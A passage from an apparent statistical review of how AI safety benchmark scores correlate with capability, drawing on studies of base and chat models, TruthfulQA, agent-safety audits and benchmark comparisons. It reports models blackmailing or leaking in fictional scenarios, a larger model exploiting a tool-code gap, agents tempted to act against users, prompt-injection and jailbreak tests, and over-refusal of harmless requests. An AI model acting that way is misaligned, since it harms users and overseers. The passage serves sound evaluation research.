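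If the base models kept their safety scores but took the capability ranking of their chat versions, the CrowS-Pairs correlation could rise from −31.6 to at most about −1, and the HarmBench correlation from −79.2 to at most about −57. None of the six benchmarks could reach its chat value this way. Most of the change must come from the safety scores.

### What chat training could change

Refusal is the most obvious possible explanation. Base models have not had the chat training that teaches models to refuse requests, so a weak base model may "resist" a harmful request mainly because it cannot write a usable answer. A stronger base model can, so it gets a lower safety score. That would produce the strongly negative correlations on HarmBench. Chat training adds refusals, and how often a model refuses depends on its developer's choices as well as its ability. This would weaken the correlation,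 as seen with plain requests (from −65.5 to −18.2) and jailbreaks. The explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it here. A direct test would check how many of the failed attacks on base models ended in incoherent text.

Answer format could affect IFEval scores. A base model may treat an instruction to write fewer than 100 words as the opening of a document, in which case its score is a poor measure of its ability. Chat training teaches models to treat such text as an instruction, so differences in ability can then show up in the scores.

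Chat training may also change how widely scores are spread. On TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues report that scores rise more steeply with the capability score among chat models (a slope of 38.2) than among base models (30.8). If chat training widens the spread on one benchmark and narrows it on another, the same amount of noise will affect the two rankings differently. A shift in the average score does not have this effect. Chat models had 11.5% more calibration error (mismatch between confidence and accuracy) on average than base models, but Ren and colleagues found no major change in the correlation between calibration error and accuracy.

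Chat training also differed between developers, each of which used its own data and methods, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training changed a correlation. The stable results are limited too, because nearly all the chat models came from the same pretraining as the base models. For example, WMDP correlates at about −90 in both pools, but the second result is not an independent replication, and the correlation might be different for models from other developers.

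### TruthfulQA: a reversal between studies

There is a larger reversal between an earlier study and the 2024 results. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. Ren and colleagues found the opposite on a multiple-choice version, with truthfulness and capability correlated at 69.7 among base models and 81.2 among chat models.

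Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do worse, because a model that learns to imitate web text also learns the false claims people often repeat there, and larger models imitate better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) also attributes the result to unwanted imitation. To rule out the wording of the questions as the cause, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on those versions.

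The main task in 2021 was to write an answer, which the researchers then marked for truth. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" scored as true. They marked separately whether the answer was informative. These are the results for GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, with the standard prompt:

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
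| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The smallest model gave more true answers partly because its answers were less informative. Across all 14 models in the four families that Lin and colleagues tested, model size has a rank correlation of −0.65 with the share of true answers and +0.75 with the share of answers that are both true and informative. Both correlations use the same models and answers, and differ only in the scoring rule.

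Ren and colleagues also tested written answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. They found correlations of 49.6 for base models and 72.9 for chat models on a score that combines truth and informativeness. The two studies agree in direction on this kind of score. The reversal appears on the multiple-choice task and on truth alone, where the 2024 correlations are 74.7 for base models and 32.8 for chat models.

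Both studies score truth alone similarly enough that the change of models is the most likely main cause of the difference between their results. The 2024 base models show the reverse of the 2021 pattern, with the more capable ones giving more true answers but fewer informative ones. The correlation between capability and informativeness is −49.1 among base models and +23.1 among chat models. This difference is 2.6 standard errors, as large as the HarmBench change.

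The multiple-choice tasks differ more. Lin and colleagues scored the share of probability that a model gave to all the true answers combined, while the later version, MC1, has one correct answer per question. The prompts in both studies opened with a few ordinary questions and answers, so the prompt is a less likely cause of this reversal. Prompts can still matter a great deal. When Lin and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3 model for written answers, its share of true answers ranged from 12.5% with a prompt that encouraged falsehoods to 58.1% with one that encouraged truthfulness, a much wider gap than the one between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models.

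Evidence that training can reverse the trend came soon after the benchmark's release. In an appendix on newer models, Lin and colleagues report that multiple-choice scores rose again with size for the largest models from Anthropic and in OpenAI's InstructGPT family, and for Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it were always prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, scores fell with size as before. This comparison isolates the effect of training better than any comparison between the 2021 and 2024 studies.

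Gopher's results are harder to interpret because either of two differences could have helped its larger versions. Its developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources, which could have removed some misconceptions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, also describes a different test format, in which the model received all the answer options before choosing one.

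The 2024 correlation is also strong among base models, so chat training cannot be the whole explanation. Better pretraining data could account for this, as could exposure to the test questions, which have been public since 2021 and may have entered later training sets. The published correlations do not separate these causes.

Results for later models are hard to add to either trend. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model answered 70.1% of the questions truthfully, far more than GPT-3 did at any size. But the study used a prompt that stressed truthfulness and another language model as the judge, and a result for one model can't show the effect of size. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) still summarises the 2021 finding as "larger models are less truthful". That summary is accurate for the models Lin and colleagues tested and the way they scored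 truth, but not for the open models of 2024.

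## What happens when more models are added

Ren and colleagues compared two fixed groups of models. Computing a correlation on a few models, then again after adding more, also shows how much it depends on the model pool. Wang, Han and colleagues did this in July 2026 for *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

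Two of the correlations moved by almost 0.7 as the pool grew from fewer than ten models to about twenty. Two others each moved by less than 0.3 when the pool doubled again, a change that sampling error can explain.

### How the audit worked

The audit started with 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Six came from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba (the Qwen models), two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Unlike Ren and colleagues' main pool, this set includes closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

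| Benchmark | What the model does | Safety score | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Reads 571 stored records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe | Specificity, the share of harmless records that it labels safe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose results contain hidden instructions (300 items) | Share of valid responses in which it does not follow them | 22 |
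| AgentHarm | Receives 44 harmful tasks, each with several steps | One minus the average share of each task that it completes | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Works in a simulated office chat that contains hidden instructions (100 items) | Resistance to the hidden instructions | 5 |

R-Judge tests whether a model recognises danger in a record of past actions, while InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo test what the model does itself. A model that attempts a harmful AgentHarm task and fails counts as safe, so a weak model can score well. Eighteen models have scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five have AgentDojo scores, which is too few for a useful correlation.

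The capability score averages each model's standardised results on MMLU (exam knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Wang and colleagues ran both tests themselves instead of using developers' published figures, and gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. The score is narrower than Ren and colleagues' composite of twelve benchmarks and does not cover planning or tool use.

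They also collected three measures from outside the four benchmarks:

- Task success on 40 simulated retail customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ²-bench.
- Avoidance of harmful acts in 100 decisions from fictional scenarios, where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.
- Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The test combines 50 forbidden requests with three published jailbreaks. With one jailbreak alone, 11 of the 22 models hit the ceiling by refusing every request.

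The audit is a preprint by independent researchers, who ran each model only once per benchmark and so could not estimate how much a second run would change the scores. The choice of questions probably matters little, because resampling the questions on the larger tests barely changed the order of the models. The fictional scenarios are the weakest measure, since comparing their blackmail and leaking halves gives an estimated reliability of only 0.70.

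Wang and colleagues wrote down hypotheses before each stage of data collection, but they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, and nobody outside the team can verify the dates of their notes. They therefore treat all their analyses as exploratory.

### A trade-off that disappeared

An early comparison of two safety benchmarks across seven models found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. Models that were better at recognising harmless records also tended to complete more of the harmful tasks, which Wang and colleagues at first read as a trade-off. Across 18 models, however, the correlation was +0.02.

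The seven-model result was weak evidence even before more models were added. Its Fisher confidence interval, −0.94 to 0.22, included zero. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about one time in seven.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this by drawing random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about the share that unrelated rankings would produce. Researchers are also more likely to notice and discuss strong correlations between benchmarks than weak ones, so the strong correlations found in a small pool of models tend to shrink when the pool grows.

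With 18 models, the correlation is +0.02, but its Fisher interval runs from −0.45 to 0.48, so the larger pool does not show that the two benchmarks are unrelated, either. The result also depends on which developers are in the pool, as Wang and colleagues found by leaving out one developer's models at a time and recalculating the correlation.

| Pair of benchmarks | Models | Developers | Correlation | Range after removing one developer |
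|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | 8 | +0.02 | −0.22 to +0.39 |
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | 9 | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | 8 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm changes most when OpenAI's or Meta's models are removed. Recalculated from the published scores, it is −0.22 without OpenAI's six models and +0.39 without Meta's three Llama models, which hide a moderate positive correlation among the other 15. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records but has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models.

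The correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm stays negative when any one developer's models are left out. The estimate is still imprecise, because with 19 models the Fisher interval around −0.33 runs from −0.68 to 0.15.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) had already reported low agreement between agent-safety benchmarks. It compared 12 models on four benchmarks using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues found 0.10, which, if there are no ties, means an average rank correlation of −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. They concluded that the rankings agreed no better than random ones. With only 12 models, however, two benchmarks with a true correlation of zero could easily show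 a correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57, so the result is weak evidence about any particular pair.

### R-Judge specificity and exam knowledge

The audit also found that the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. Under Ren and colleagues' 40% rule, specificity would have looked like another measure of capability with nine models but like something separate with 20.

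Sampling error is a less plausible explanation for this drop than for the loss of the trade-off. The Fisher intervals are 0.43 to 0.97 for nine models and −0.30 to 0.56 for 20. They overlap slightly, but the first nine models are probably among the 20, which makes overlap a poor test because the two estimates share data. On that assumption, the standard error of the difference between their Fisher z values is √(1/6 − 1/17), or 0.33. The difference is 1.09, which is 3.3 standard errors, or 2.7 with the wider variance for rank correlations. The same calculation for the trade-off gives 1.8 standard errors, or 1.6 with the wider variance.

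That calculation treats the first nine models as a random sample of the later pool, which they may not have been. A few unusual models among nine can produce a high correlation. Wang and colleagues also replaced developers' MMLU figures with their own measurements during the project, which may have contributed to the drop.

The correlation of 0.16 depends less on which developers are included than the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm does. Removing one developer at a time gives values from 0.04 to 0.32, all below the 40% line. The result holds only when R-Judge is scored by specificity. Other ways of scoring it give much higher correlations on the same 20 models.

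### From 21 models to about 40

Wang and colleagues enlarged the pool further in two stages. According to their notes, they began on 7 July 2026 with eight candidate models, to check whether R-Judge specificity predicts avoidance of harmful acts. They used a partial correlation, which removes the part that each score shares with capability. This correlation fell from 0.41 across 18 models to 0.23 across 25, below the 0.30 they had required to continue, so they ran R-Judge on no further models. Some of the fall came from the choice of original models, because the correlation was already 0.37 across all 20 original models with the necessary scores, rather than only the 18 that had completed every benchmark.

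On 9 July they chose 17 more candidate models and tested them on capability, avoidance of harmful acts and jailbreak resistance. They excluded some for technical reasons. For example, Kimi K2.6 and two Nemotron 3 models gave too few usable answers or reasoned without stopping. The exclusion rules did not depend on how safe the models were, but the excluded models could still differ from the rest. The final pool had 41 models from 12 developers, and 40 of them had usable results on the fictional scenarios.

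The table shows how capability correlates with avoidance of harmful acts. A negative correlation means that more capable models blackmailed or leaked more often.

| Models | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Whole pool | 40 | −0.16 |

(The original 21 models gave −0.44 before the expansion. Standardising MMLU and GPQA on the larger pool slightly changes how much each contributes to the capability score, which gives −0.45.)

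The correlation moved from −0.44 to −0.16, but the uncertainty is too large to establish that it really weakened. Wang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws models at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation each time. The 95% interval is −0.85 to 0.09 for the original pool and −0.54 to 0.22 for the enlarged one. They also bootstrapped the change itself, taking into account that the large pool contains the small one. They estimated a change of +0.27, with an interval of −0.25 to 0.78, so the true correlation could have risen a lot, stayed the same or fallen.

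Comparing the original models with the new ones avoids the overlap and leads to the same conclusion. The Fisher z values for −0.45 and +0.07 differ by 0.55, and the standard error of that difference is √(1/18 + 1/16), or 0.34. The gap is therefore 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, a study would need about 54 models in each group, or more if models from the same developer resemble each other.

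The measured correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability rose from +0.08 across 21 models to +0.34 across 41. The interval for the larger pool, 0.03 to 0.60, excludes zero, which is modest evidence that more capable models in that pool resist jailbreaks better. But the interval also contains the original value of 0.08, so it isn't evidence that the correlation changed. Wang and colleagues estimate the change itself at +0.26, with an interval of −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero.

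The prediction before the second stage was that the correlation with avoidance of harmful acts would end up between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but the interval did not exclude −0.44. The prediction was also easier to meet than it sounds, because the final figure included the first-stage results and the original models.

A different mix of developers could explain the weaker correlation. To check this, Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the enlarged pool, with the same number of models per developer as the original set. The median correlation was −0.17, almost the same as for the whole pool, so the mix of developers alone does not explain the difference. The data are consistent with either a change between generations of models or chance.

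### Models from the same developer

With the larger pool, Wang and colleagues could also calculate the correlation between capability and each kind of safety among each of six developers' models.

| Developer | Models | Avoidance of harmful acts | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
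| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The correlation between capability and safety differs in sign between developers, and the averages are close to zero. It is positive for Anthropic's models and negative for Mistral's, so a conclusion drawn from one developer's models may not hold for another's.

These correlations are very imprecise, however. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect correlation of +1 or −1 arises by chance one time in 12. None of the 12 correlations in the table is statistically significant on its own. A rough combined test adds up (n − 1)ρ² over the six developers. If capability and safety were unrelated within every developer, this sum would exceed 12.6 about one time in 20. It is 12.3 for avoidance of harmful acts and 8.7 for jailbreak resistance, so chance could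 have produced the mixture of signs in both columns.

Differences between developers are better supported. Across the seven developers with at least three models, Wang and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for capability, 34% of the remaining variation in safety ranks was between developers for avoidance of harmful acts, and 57% for jailbreak resistance. Removing one developer at a time changed these figures to 27–39% and 41–69%, respectively. Among models with similar capability scores, o3-mini avoided harmful acts in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek V3 in 19%.

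The earlier calculation of the effective number of models for Ren and colleagues' chat models assumed that half of the variation in safety not explained by capability lies between families. The audit's figures measure something similar and suggest that this assumption was realistic. They do not show that a developer's safety training caused the differences between families, because the capability score omits abilities that could also affect how an agent behaves.

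Studies also find that the relationship between model size and safety varies by model family. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports no general correlation between size and safety, although larger models were less safe within the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares two sizes in each of two families. In 12.5% of the cases where the smaller gpt-oss model behaved safely, the larger one did not. In some of these cases, the larger model investigated its environment more deeply, found a setting or a gap in a tool's code and exploited it. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe and the smaller one failed in 16.2% of cases, while the reverse happened in 1.2%.

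These directions are the opposite of those in the audit, where more capable OpenAI models (a group that includes gpt-oss) avoided harmful acts more often and more capable Qwen models did so less often. The two studies used different models and tests, so both results could be right. But the correlation within one developer's models is not fixed, and neither is the pooled correlation for a benchmark.

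In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviewed published trends with model size and also found no common direction. Some risks grew with size, some shrank and many showed mixed results. Most of the comparisons used two to five sizes from a single family. Canale also ran a more controlled experiment, applying one training recipe to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and measuring how much computing power each needed to reach a fixed safety target. The computing power needed to reach the target for false answers hardly changed with size. The amount needed for risky stated preferences grew roughly as size to the power 0.48, so a model twice as large needed about 1.4 times as much. The experiment measured the computing power needed to make a model safe rather than how safe it already was.

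### A contrast that stayed stable

In the original pool, the gap between capability's correlations with task success and with avoidance of harmful acts was much steadier than the trade-off. Across the 20 models with all the necessary scores, these correlations were +0.60 and −0.41, respectively. The gap, calculated from the unrounded correlations, was 1.00, with a bootstrap interval of 0.49 to 1.48.

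When Wang and colleagues removed any one developer's models, the gap stayed between 0.90 and 1.16. To allow for similarities between models from the same company, they also resampled whole developers instead of single models, which gave an interval of 0.59 to 1.49. In random sets of ten models, the gap always had the same direction and was at least 0.5 in 97% of draws. By contrast, the sign of the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm depended on which developer they left out.

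The measured correlation between exam knowledge and avoiding harmful acts is negative, but the true correlation could be zero. The gap between this correlation and the one for retail tasks can still be well supported, because both come from the same models and the gap is large relative to its uncertainty. The safest reading is that exam knowledge predicted success on retail tasks much better than it predicted avoidance of harm in the fictional scenarios.

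Wang and colleagues did not measure task success on the new models, so nobody knows whether the contrast holds in the larger pool. If task success kept its correlation of +0.60 there, the gap would shrink to about 0.76.

The capability-adjusted correlation between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance was also fairly steady. It was 0.72 across 19 models, and resampling whole developers gives a wide interval that stays above zero (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so some agreement is expected.

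### Frontier models in 2026

No one appears to have repeated Ren and colleagues' full procedure, with a broad capability composite and many safety benchmarks, on a pool of 2026 frontier models. The audit's enlarged pool comes closer than most studies, but it includes the 21 original models, and the added models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Several benchmark papers report correlations of narrower scope for recent models.

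The most recent study, *AgentPerturb* (2026), measures how much an agent's performance drops when researchers disturb its interactions with its environment. It compares ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as the capability score. More capable models tended to lose less performance, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant on both benchmarks. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The study also covers only one part of safety, robustness to disturbances.

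*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate phones, including Claude Opus 4.6. General performance on phone tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 (Fisher interval 0.56 to 0.98) with producing a relevant action at safety-critical moments, but only 0.24 (−0.56 to 0.81) with choosing safely once the model had produced one. Eight models are enough to show that the first correlation is positive, but the second could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

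*HarmProfile* (2026) examined how harmful models' responses can be across 15 categories. More capable models tended to produce more harmful content, with a correlation of 0.35 and a p-value of 0.149, which together imply a sample of about 18 models. When the scale is reversed so that higher scores mean safer, the correlation is −0.35, with an interval from −0.70 to 0.14.

A study can have many data points but few models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages, for 100 combinations. Attacks tended to succeed less often where a model scored higher on a multilingual version of MMLU, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after each model's average and each language's average were removed. Almost all of the relation therefore came from overall differences between models or between languages, and there were only ten of each.

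*PropensityBench* found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safety among 2025 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top for ability but often made unsafe choices. Claude 4 Sonnet was also rated highly for ability but made far fewer unsafe choices.

Other comparisons of recent models suggest that large differences between developers persist:

- *AM-Bench* (2026) placed ten frontier models in fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to act against its instructions or its users' interests. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 62.1% of cases on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never.
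- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people tried to make 13 models follow hidden instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the paper concludes that model family and training method mattered more than raw capability.
- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights in everyday situations, gives separate scores for capability and for avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.
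- AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that the effectiveness of safeguards can vary hugely with the developer and the type of harmful request.

The data for a more direct calculation may already exist. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tests frontier models itself and publishes separate capability and risk rankings on a public dashboard. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the risk ranking averages six tests of high-risk behaviour. Correlating the two rankings would give a capabilities correlation for current frontier models, although their narrow range of capability would probably make it lower than the correlation across a broader pool of models.

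## What happens when the benchmarks or the metrics change

A capabilities correlation can also change with the same models if researchers change the safety benchmark, its scoring rule or the tests that define capability. In some cases, changing only the scoring rule moves the correlation by more than 0.5, close to the largest changes seen when researchers added models.

### Fifty-six benchmarks on one set of models

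*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues, reports the broadest comparison of this kind. They ran 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks on 53 chat models. The open models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the closed ones include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o1.

Each benchmark has a concept label, based mainly on what its creators said it measures. The four capability concepts are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The seven safety concepts are refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), bias, ethics, privacy, safety detection and unsafe behaviour. If the labels are meaningful, two benchmarks with the same label should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks with different labels should agree less.

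The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range, so the scores hardly separated the models. The other four measured whether models followed an output format rather than their ability. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, asked for one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

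Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label is 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection benchmarks often have correlations near or below zero. Except for summarisation, capability benchmarks correlate as strongly across labels as within them.

Replacing a reasoning test with a knowledge test will usually change a capability ranking only a little, but replacing one bias test with another can change both the safety ranking and its correlation with capabilities a lot. A concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate with each other, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

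Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks have an average correlation of −0.42 with each other when both are scored so that higher is better. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. If the more capable models in a pool are also more cautious, a refusal benchmark could correlate positively with capabilities and an over-refusal benchmark negatively.

Desai and colleagues also compared the answers question by question. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two statistical models, one that gives each language model a single ability for both tests and one that gives it a separate ability for each. They compared how well the two predicted held-back answers using AUC, the probability that a random correct answer is ranked above a random wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label and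 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label.

This check sometimes disagrees with the correlation between total scores. Scores on CALM, a bias test, and EntityMatching, a reasoning test, correlate at 0.57, but modeling the two tests with separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.063. Two benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring the same ability, so a high capabilities correlation does not prove that a safety test measures only capability.

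The study left out tasks with more than one turn, so it does not cover AI agents. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found, in a comparison of 12 models, that the rankings from four of them agreed no better than random rankings. Three of the four, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, are also used in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit by Wang and colleagues. Among the audit's 18 shared models, GPT-4.1 nano ranks first on InjecAgent and 13th on AgentHarm. A correlation between capabilities and one agent benchmark is therefore weak evidence about agent safety in general.

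### The format of the answers

Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate because the benchmarks use the same answer format. Desai and colleagues tested this on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, which use three formats: multiple choice, short answers matched against a reference, and free text graded by another language model.

A shared format predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. In a regression that included both, the coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model was the judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

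These coefficients are hard to interpret because format and concept overlap. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The exception, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. But that is a single benchmark, and a regression cannot reliably separate the effects of format and concept when the two nearly always occur together.

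The bias benchmarks give clearer evidence because several of them score race and gender separately. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlate far more strongly than, for example, gender scores from two different benchmarks. The average difference in correlation is 0.72. The design of the benchmark therefore affects how these scores correlate much more than the group being scored does.

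Most capability benchmarks use multiple choice or exact answers, so a safety benchmark in the same format may correlate with capability partly because models that handle the format badly score lower on both. Format cannot explain all the correlations, though. In Ren and colleagues' results, the multiple-choice tests of sycophancy and hazardous knowledge correlate negatively with capability, while MT-Bench, where a language model marks free-text answers, correlates at 78.7%. Putting the same safety questions to the same models as multiple choice and as free text would show how much of a correlation comes from format.

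### A bias test that ranks models like a reasoning test

BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The item doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that just reasons badly.

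BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like a bias test. Desai and colleagues found that its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They computed the interval with a cluster bootstrap over model families to account for the similarity of related models.

In the 2024 study, BBQ's correlation with capability also depends on which questions are scored and how. Among the chat models, accuracy on questions whose text contains the answer has a 76.8% correlation with capability. On ambiguous questions, where Ren and colleagues scored how rarely a model falls back on stereotypes, the correlation for the same models is −37.3%. BBQ includes the questions with clear answers as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind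 reported them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

Developers still rely on BBQ accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the release documents for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A better BBQ score may just mean that the model reasons better.

A second bias benchmark, the fairness part of DecodingTrust, ranks models more like a knowledge test, but in reverse order. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their race, gender, age and education, and lose points when their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may predict larger differences and so score worse. By the same method, OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, clearly belongs with the other over-refusal tests.

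### The same results on older and newer models

Desai and colleagues also checked whether their conclusions depend on the age of the models. They split the pool into 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and retested nine main results on each half. Eight of the nine held in both halves.

| Result | All 53 models | Before October 2024 | From October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
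| Average agreement within capability concepts minus agreement within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Agreement of capability benchmarks with the same label minus those with different labels | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| How much closer four safety concepts are to capability than to other safety concepts | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Correlation between refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
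| Format coefficient minus concept coefficient (two formats) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Agreement within one bias benchmark minus agreement about one social group | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| How much closer BBQ accuracy is to reasoning than to bias | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| How much closer DecodingTrust fairness is to knowledge than to bias | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| How much closer OR-Bench is to capability than to over-refusal | −0.52 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

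Only the OR-Bench result did not hold. Its sign stayed the same, but with half the models, its confidence interval included zero.

Every result has the same direction in the older half of the models, which includes Llama 2, and in the newer half, which includes DeepSeek V4-flash. This is the best available evidence that findings about benchmarks can hold when the models change. The gap between capability and safety is larger among the newer models, so it would be hard to explain the weak agreement among safety benchmarks as an artefact of old, weak models.

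However, most of the nine results are averages over many pairs of benchmarks. Averaging cancels out much of the error in single correlations, so an average can stay the same while some of the correlations in it rise and others fall. None of the nine is the capabilities correlation of a single safety benchmark, which is the kind that shifted between base and chat models and when Wang and colleagues enlarged their pool.

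The criteria were also lenient. Most results counted as holding if they kept their sign or stayed statistically significant, so the gap between capability and safety counted as holding even though it grew from 0.21 to 0.38. Both halves contain small and large models from many of the same developers, so the split does not test whether the results hold among only frontier models or only one company's models.

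Changing the judge affected the results less than changing the models. When Desai and colleagues replaced their default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks, no result moved by more than 0.06. They could not run this check on benchmarks such as HarmBench that come with their own judge.

### Two measures of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues measured this in two ways on the same models and the same questions from MMLU. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, and the root-mean-square calibration error at only 20.1%. (Here accuracy takes the place of the composite capability score.)

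A short derivation explains the gap. Suppose a model has confidence c in its answers to a group of questions and is right with probability p. Its squared error is (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. The average is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which rearranges to

average squared error = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the sum of two terms averaged over all levels of confidence. The first term, (p − c)², is the squared calibration error. The second, refinement, depends only on how often the model is right. Root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the averaged first term, so it excludes refinement.

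In an invented example, model A is right half the time and always 50% confident, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B is right 90% of the time but always 70% confident, so its calibration is off by 20 points. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to the variance in correctness, which gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for A and 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 for B. Lower is better, so B scores better on what is supposed to be a measure of calibration because it gets more answers right.

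In this simple form, refinement also shrinks as accuracy falls further below 50%. The version that Ren and colleagues define averages the squared error over all answer options, so the score improves with accuracy for weak models too. On questions with four options, a calibrated model that guesses at random scores 0.188, and one that is right half the time scores 0.167 if it spreads its remaining confidence evenly.

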